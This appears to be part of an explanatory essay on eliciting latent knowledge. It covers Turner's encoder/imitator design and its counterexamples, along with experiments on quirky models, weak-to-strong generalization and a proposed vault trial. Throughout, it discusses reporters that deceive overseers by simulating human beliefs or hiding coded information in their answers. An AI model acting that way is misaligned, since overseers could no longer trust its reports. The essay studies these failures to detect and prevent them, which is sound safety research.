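Suppose the system has 90 computation steps and the imitator gets a third of them. The predictor runs for 30 steps. An *encoder* then converts its state into beliefs in the human net, and the imitator reasons from them for 30 steps. A *decoder* passes the results back to the predictor, which runs for the last 30. The encoder then converts the predictor's final state into beliefs in the human net, and the reporter reads the answer from those. Developers keep the imitator fixed and train everything else together, both to forecast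 the video and to answer questions.

The hope is that human reasoning helps most when it starts from the truth. An imitator given the belief that a thief is behind the door can help predict what the camera will show next. If the encoder only fills in what a viewer would believe anyway, the system wastes a third of its computing time and its forecasts get worse. The reporter is easier to train than before because it only has to pick out the right human belief.

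Like imitative generalization, this approach scores a translation by how much it improves predictions made with human reasoning. But the imitator receives only a description of one situation, in terms a person already uses, and never learns the AI's model of the world. After training, developers can also use the predictor alone to make predictions and the human net only to answer questions, so Turner expects the system to predict about as well as an ordinary one.

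Turner tests the design against several counterexamples. The encoder might translate honestly in the middle of the computation, when this helps the forecast, but simulate human beliefs at the end, when only the questions are left to answer. He would prevent this by randomly varying when the imitator takes over and for how long, and by letting the imitator reason further before the reporter reads its beliefs. The encoder then shouldn't be able to tell whether its translation will be used to forecast or to answer questions. An encoder might also translate accurately only in situations that people could understand by themselves. Turner finds it implausible that training would produce such an encoder, but he allows that it may count as a counterexample under the worst-case rules.

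He has no answer to a counterexample from Evan Hubinger. The encoder computes what extra cameras in the vault would show and gives the imitator these imaginary videos. They are accurate throughout training and help the imitator reason, so both the forecasts and the answers are good. Later, someone steals the diamond in a way that would fool the imaginary cameras as well as the real one. The imitator still answers that the diamond is there, even though the predictor has inferred that it is gone.

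Leo Gao pointed out to Turner that the method is also still vulnerable if simulating a person takes less computation than translating honestly. The encoder could then use simulation to set the few beliefs the questions concern, and use the rest of the human net to store the predictor's own calculations.

A commenter asked why the system would explain anything to the imitator when it could show it a few video clips and use the imitator's reaction to judge which looked most realistic, without revealing where the diamond was. Turner agreed that the current design would lead to this. He gave a 90% chance that every simple design has a counterexample.

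The largest group of prizewinners in the Alignment Research Center's contest had the related idea of rewarding a reporter whose answers help another AI with some task. Such a reporter can hide useful information in its choice of words. Developers can prevent this by allowing only a few possible answers, but the reporter can still encode information in its answers to questions that people can't check, which often include whether someone has tampered with the camera. One entry, *elk sub note taking in internal rollouts*, describes a version in which the reporter has to be useful to the AI itself, and acknowledges that hidden information is its biggest flaw.

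The penalized game offers some protection against hidden codes because a real person plays it. She can read a piece of z, notice that it makes no sense as a statement about the vault, and refuse to rely on it afterwards. Turner's frozen imitator can't do this. But if z is so large that her assistants have to read it for her, she may never see the piece that carries the code.

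## Testing whether a reporter translates or imitates its overseers

All the penalties on the reporter rely on guesses about what training will produce. Experiments could replace some of these guesses with measurements, but only if they include questions that a direct translator and a human simulator would answer differently.

When overseers who use z answer a question correctly, a translator and a simulator would both agree with them, so no number of such questions can distinguish the two. A question that the overseers get wrong is far more informative. If a translator would answer it correctly 90% of the time and a simulator 5% of the time, one correct answer multiplies the odds that the reporter is a translator by 18.

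### What a test needs

Experimenters have to know the true answer to tell whether a reporter that disagrees with its overseers is right, but the method is meant for questions that nobody can answer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, point out that researchers can't measure progress in subjects where experts struggle, because there are no true answers to compare with. One workaround is "sandwiching", in which experts know the answers but the method under test may use labels only from people or models that know less.

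The overseers also have to make predictable mistakes when they use z. If they guess, a simulator has no pattern to learn. It helps to offer more than two possible answers, because on a yes-or-no question any reporter that gets the answer wrong agrees with the mistaken overseers, even if it isn't imitating them.

Finally, the predictor has to hold the right information, or an honest reporter would fail too. Experimenters can check this with a *probe*, a classifier trained to read an answer from a network's internal activity. If a probe trained on true answers succeeds on new cases, the information is probably there. The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one might work out the answer by itself. The probe should also do much worse when it gets only the raw footage. Ideally, the predictor's forecasts also depend on the information. For example, the predictor might correctly forecast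 that an empty pedestal will appear once a tampered camera recovers.

These requirements conflict, because the search for z is supposed to give overseers what the predictor has learned. The better z is, the fewer suitable questions remain. If z matched the predictor and kept human concepts, no suitable questions would remain, but imitation would then be harmless. For a weaker z, experimenters can create suitable questions by removing a part of z that they understand.

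### Recovering the truth from "quirky" models

The models in the experiment by Mallen and colleagues are now outdated, but its design meets most of these requirements. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, which gave them 96 "quirky" models. Training rewarded the correct answer when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and a particular mistake when the name was Bob. On addition problems, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he thinks 26 + 31 is 67. In film and product reviews, he looks only for words from a list of 2,000 positive ones.

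The researchers then trained probes on the models' activity for prompts with Alice. Such a probe could learn to detect either the correct answer or what the model is about to say. These differ in Bob's prompts but are the same in Alice's, just as the vault's two reporters give the same answers in training.

The measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's:

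| Probe | AUROC on hard questions |
|---|---|
| Trained on Bob's labels, tested with Bob | 0.53 |
| Trained on Alice's easy questions, tested with Bob | 0.79 |
| Trained on true labels, tested with Alice | 0.87 |

The middle row recovers about 75% of the gap between the other two on average, though the same type of probe recovered 92% on the sentiment of reviews and only 40% on science questions.

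Mallen and colleagues also checked that the models still represented the true answer when they answered as Bob. A probe trained on true answers scored about 0.86 on Bob's prompts, nearly the same as on Alice's. Probes in the middle layers tended to predict the true answer, but probes in the later layers sometimes predicted the model's output instead. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as at the best layer. They could identify this layer using only the trusted questions.

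These results are encouraging for direct translation, but Bob's mistakes come from short fixed rules, while people who reason with z might make mistakes that are much harder to tell apart from good answers. The successful probes also never trained on Bob's labels, so the experiment measured how well honesty carries over from clean labels, not how a reporter behaves after learning from mistaken ones.

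Researchers at EleutherAI, who did much of this work, tried to improve the probes by requiring the same answer to paraphrases of a statement. On the quirky models, their best settings reached an average AUROC of 0.648 across all layers, compared with 0.63 for a much simpler probe. They described the project's empirical work as largely unsuccessful.

### Students that copy their supervisors' mistakes

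Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did train on labels that included mistakes. They had a small language model label a set of questions, then fine-tuned a larger one on those labels. The larger model usually became more accurate than the small one that supervised it. These experiments used models from the GPT-4 family and are also dated, but they include some of the most direct measurements of a model copying its supervisor's errors.

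One measurement compares the student's rate of agreement with its supervisor to the supervisor's accuracy. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%. They can agree on a correct answer for at most 70% of questions, so the student repeats the supervisor's mistake on at least 10%. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students had copied some errors.

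The copying increased during training. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once. On language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap between the supervisor and a student trained on true labels. But finding that peak required the true labels, which the vault's owner wouldn't have. Adding a training penalty that lets the student disagree confidently with its supervisor reduced the copying.

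Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. This would be very good news if it also held for the errors of human overseers, but Burns and colleagues warn that it may not. Their students had never learned to predict smaller language models, but future models will probably be very good at predicting people.

To see how much this matters, they made imitation trivial by including the supervisor's answer in each question, phrased as an opinion and followed by a request for the student's own. The students then recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. In another experiment, they replaced the supervisors' errors with the same number of random errors. The students became substantially more accurate than their labels, because random errors have no pattern to copy.

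This supports Friedl and colleagues' distinction between random and predictable mistakes, and it means the number of mistakes is a poor guide to the danger.

### What later work has added

Later theoretical work has mostly tried to explain why students don't simply imitate their supervisors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several earlier explanations. The student may be able to represent more than its supervisor, training may penalize it more heavily or differently, or training may stop before it has absorbed the supervisor's errors. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed simple image networks mathematically and found a pattern similar to the one in the language models. With plenty of data, the student corrects its supervisor's labels early in training, but further training can make it worse.

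This is a warning for imitative generalization, because its final model has to match human answers closely. If honesty depends on stopping training early, a closer fit to those answers would remove it.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers systematically biased supervisors, which resemble people who share a false z. It proposes retraining the student on the examples where the student is most confident. That could help if the student is more confident in what it knows than in what it has copied, but it might also be very confident in a claim that every overseer accepts.

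*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) studies complementary knowledge as a possible source of the same gains. It tests whether the similarity between supervisor and student before training predicts how much the student will improve, using 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. A good z would make the overseers' knowledge more like the predictor's, so a reporter would have less room to surpass the overseers. A small improvement over them would then be only weak evidence of imitation.

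*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) comes closer to a test with real people. Five annotators saw pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and chose which was more likely to be the man's. They were right 60% of the time. A language model reached 80% without human labels, the same as when it learned from the true answers. So the true answers were known, people often got them wrong, and the model had better information. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels didn't bring out all of this ability.

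The method that worked looks for a logically consistent set of labels that the model can predict from one another. It finds whatever distinction is most prominent in the model. It did no better than guessing when the researchers defined good poems as those that mention the sun.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how well elicitation methods work when a feature other than truth is prominent. They gave a language model pairs of solutions to maths problems, one correct and one incorrect, and mentioned a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation, which is presumably less prominent, usually lowered it by less than 5. On statements by politicians and others, nearly every method followed political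 leaning more closely than factual correctness, even when the prompt asked for correctness.

An overseer's beliefs could easily be another prominent feature, and they would be harder to notice than punctuation. Canavan and colleagues also trained several methods to recognize malicious computer commands using examples that were 99% or 100% safe. A vault's data would be similarly unbalanced, since most recordings show a safe diamond. Only a probe trained on separate, easy questions scored above 0.75 AUROC, reaching 0.87 with a large model but 0.67 with a smaller one. Combining methods helped only in part, and Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may stay hidden until one is catastrophic.

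None of these experiments trains a reporter on answers from overseers who have adopted a learned model. Mallen and colleagues took their false labels from fixed rules, Burns and colleagues took theirs from smaller models, and the blog readers had no help. The AlphaZero study taught people concepts from a network but didn't train a model on their answers. The results show that both translation and imitation can happen, but they don't show which one z would make more likely.

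### A trial with three groups of overseers

A trial of imitative generalization could use a simulated vault containing a diamond. The simulator records the diamond's location at every moment, so the experimenters know the truth, while the predictor learns only from footage and the actuators' movements. Each question is about where the diamond is and has four possible answers: on its pedestal, in a thief's bag, elsewhere in the building, or outside.

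The experimenters randomly divide the overseers into three groups. One group watches the recordings unaided, another also reads an AI's explanation of each recording, and the third studies z and reasons with it. The experimenters include the group with explanations because any AI help might improve the labels, and the trial should measure what people gain from adopting a model. Everyone gets the same recordings and the same total time. Developers then train a separate reporter on each group's labels, using the same predictor and the same number of examples.

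Suppose z explains the attack on the computer's memory, but the experimenters have removed everything in it about the attack that heats the camera. No overseer knows about heating. The training recordings include memory attacks but no heating attacks, so people who use z can label every recording correctly. The final test includes both attacks.

The experimenters also train a reporter on true answers for both attacks, to find out how much a reporter can read from the predictor. Suppose it answers 93% of new questions correctly. The table gives invented percentages of true answers for the other three reporters. The last three columns show alternative outcomes for the heating attack.

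| Source of training labels | Memory attack | Heating: translation | Heating: imitation | Heating: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided overseers | 7% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Overseers with AI explanations | 38% | 9% | 6% | 8% |
| Overseers using z | 92% | 89% | 5% | 46% |

The memory attack can't show whether a reporter translates or imitates its overseers, because a reporter that simulates people using z would do just as well as one that translates. A rise from 7% to 92% would still be a real success, since it would show that z improved the labels and that the reporter learned from them.

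The heating attack can distinguish translation from imitation. If the reporter trained on z users scores 89%, it finds the diamond in cases that all its overseers miss and does almost as well as the reporter trained on true answers, which would be good evidence of translation. If it scores 5% and nearly always says "on its pedestal" in the other cases, as people using z would, it is imitating them.

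A score of 46% is harder to interpret. Suppose another 24% of the answers match the overseers' mistake, and the remaining 30% are wrong in some other way. The reporter might translate some recordings and imitate people on others, or it might be unreliable. Testing many different attacks and scoring each separately would help distinguish these cases. If the reporter is nearly always right about half the attacks and repeats the overseers' mistake about the rest, it has learned part of a translation, which wouldn't be visible in the average. The experimenters should also repeat the training several times, since gradient descent might produce a different reporter each time.

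The trial would also be inconclusive if even the reporter trained on true answers failed on the heating attack, because the predictor might have learned nothing about heating. If the reporter trained on unaided overseers scored 90% on the memory attack, it would already have gone beyond its labels, as many of the student models did in Burns and colleagues' experiments, and there would be little reason to use z.

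A second version of the trial would include a few heating attacks in the training recordings, where people using z will mislabel them. A reporter that copied those mistakes would then get the highest reward, but real training may not produce one. The experimenters could raise the share of mislabelled recordings from zero to, say, 1%, and test the reporter at regular intervals to see when it begins to repeat the mistake.

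Replacing the people with a small language model that reads z would be cheaper and a sensible first step. But it would probably make the method look safer than it is, because the errors of small models seem hard for large models to copy. Burns and colleagues suggest checking their results with human supervisors, such as eight-year-olds. The same check seems necessary here, especially if the predictor has learned a lot about people.

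Even with human overseers, a reporter could pass the test by simulating someone who, like the experimenters, knows about the heating attack. To prevent this, a computer could generate some of the vault's physics at random and hide the rules from everyone until the reporters have answered. The computer would then check the overseers' answers against its own record to find the attacks they missed. No person would have known about those attacks, so a reporter that answered correctly must have used what the predictor had learned.
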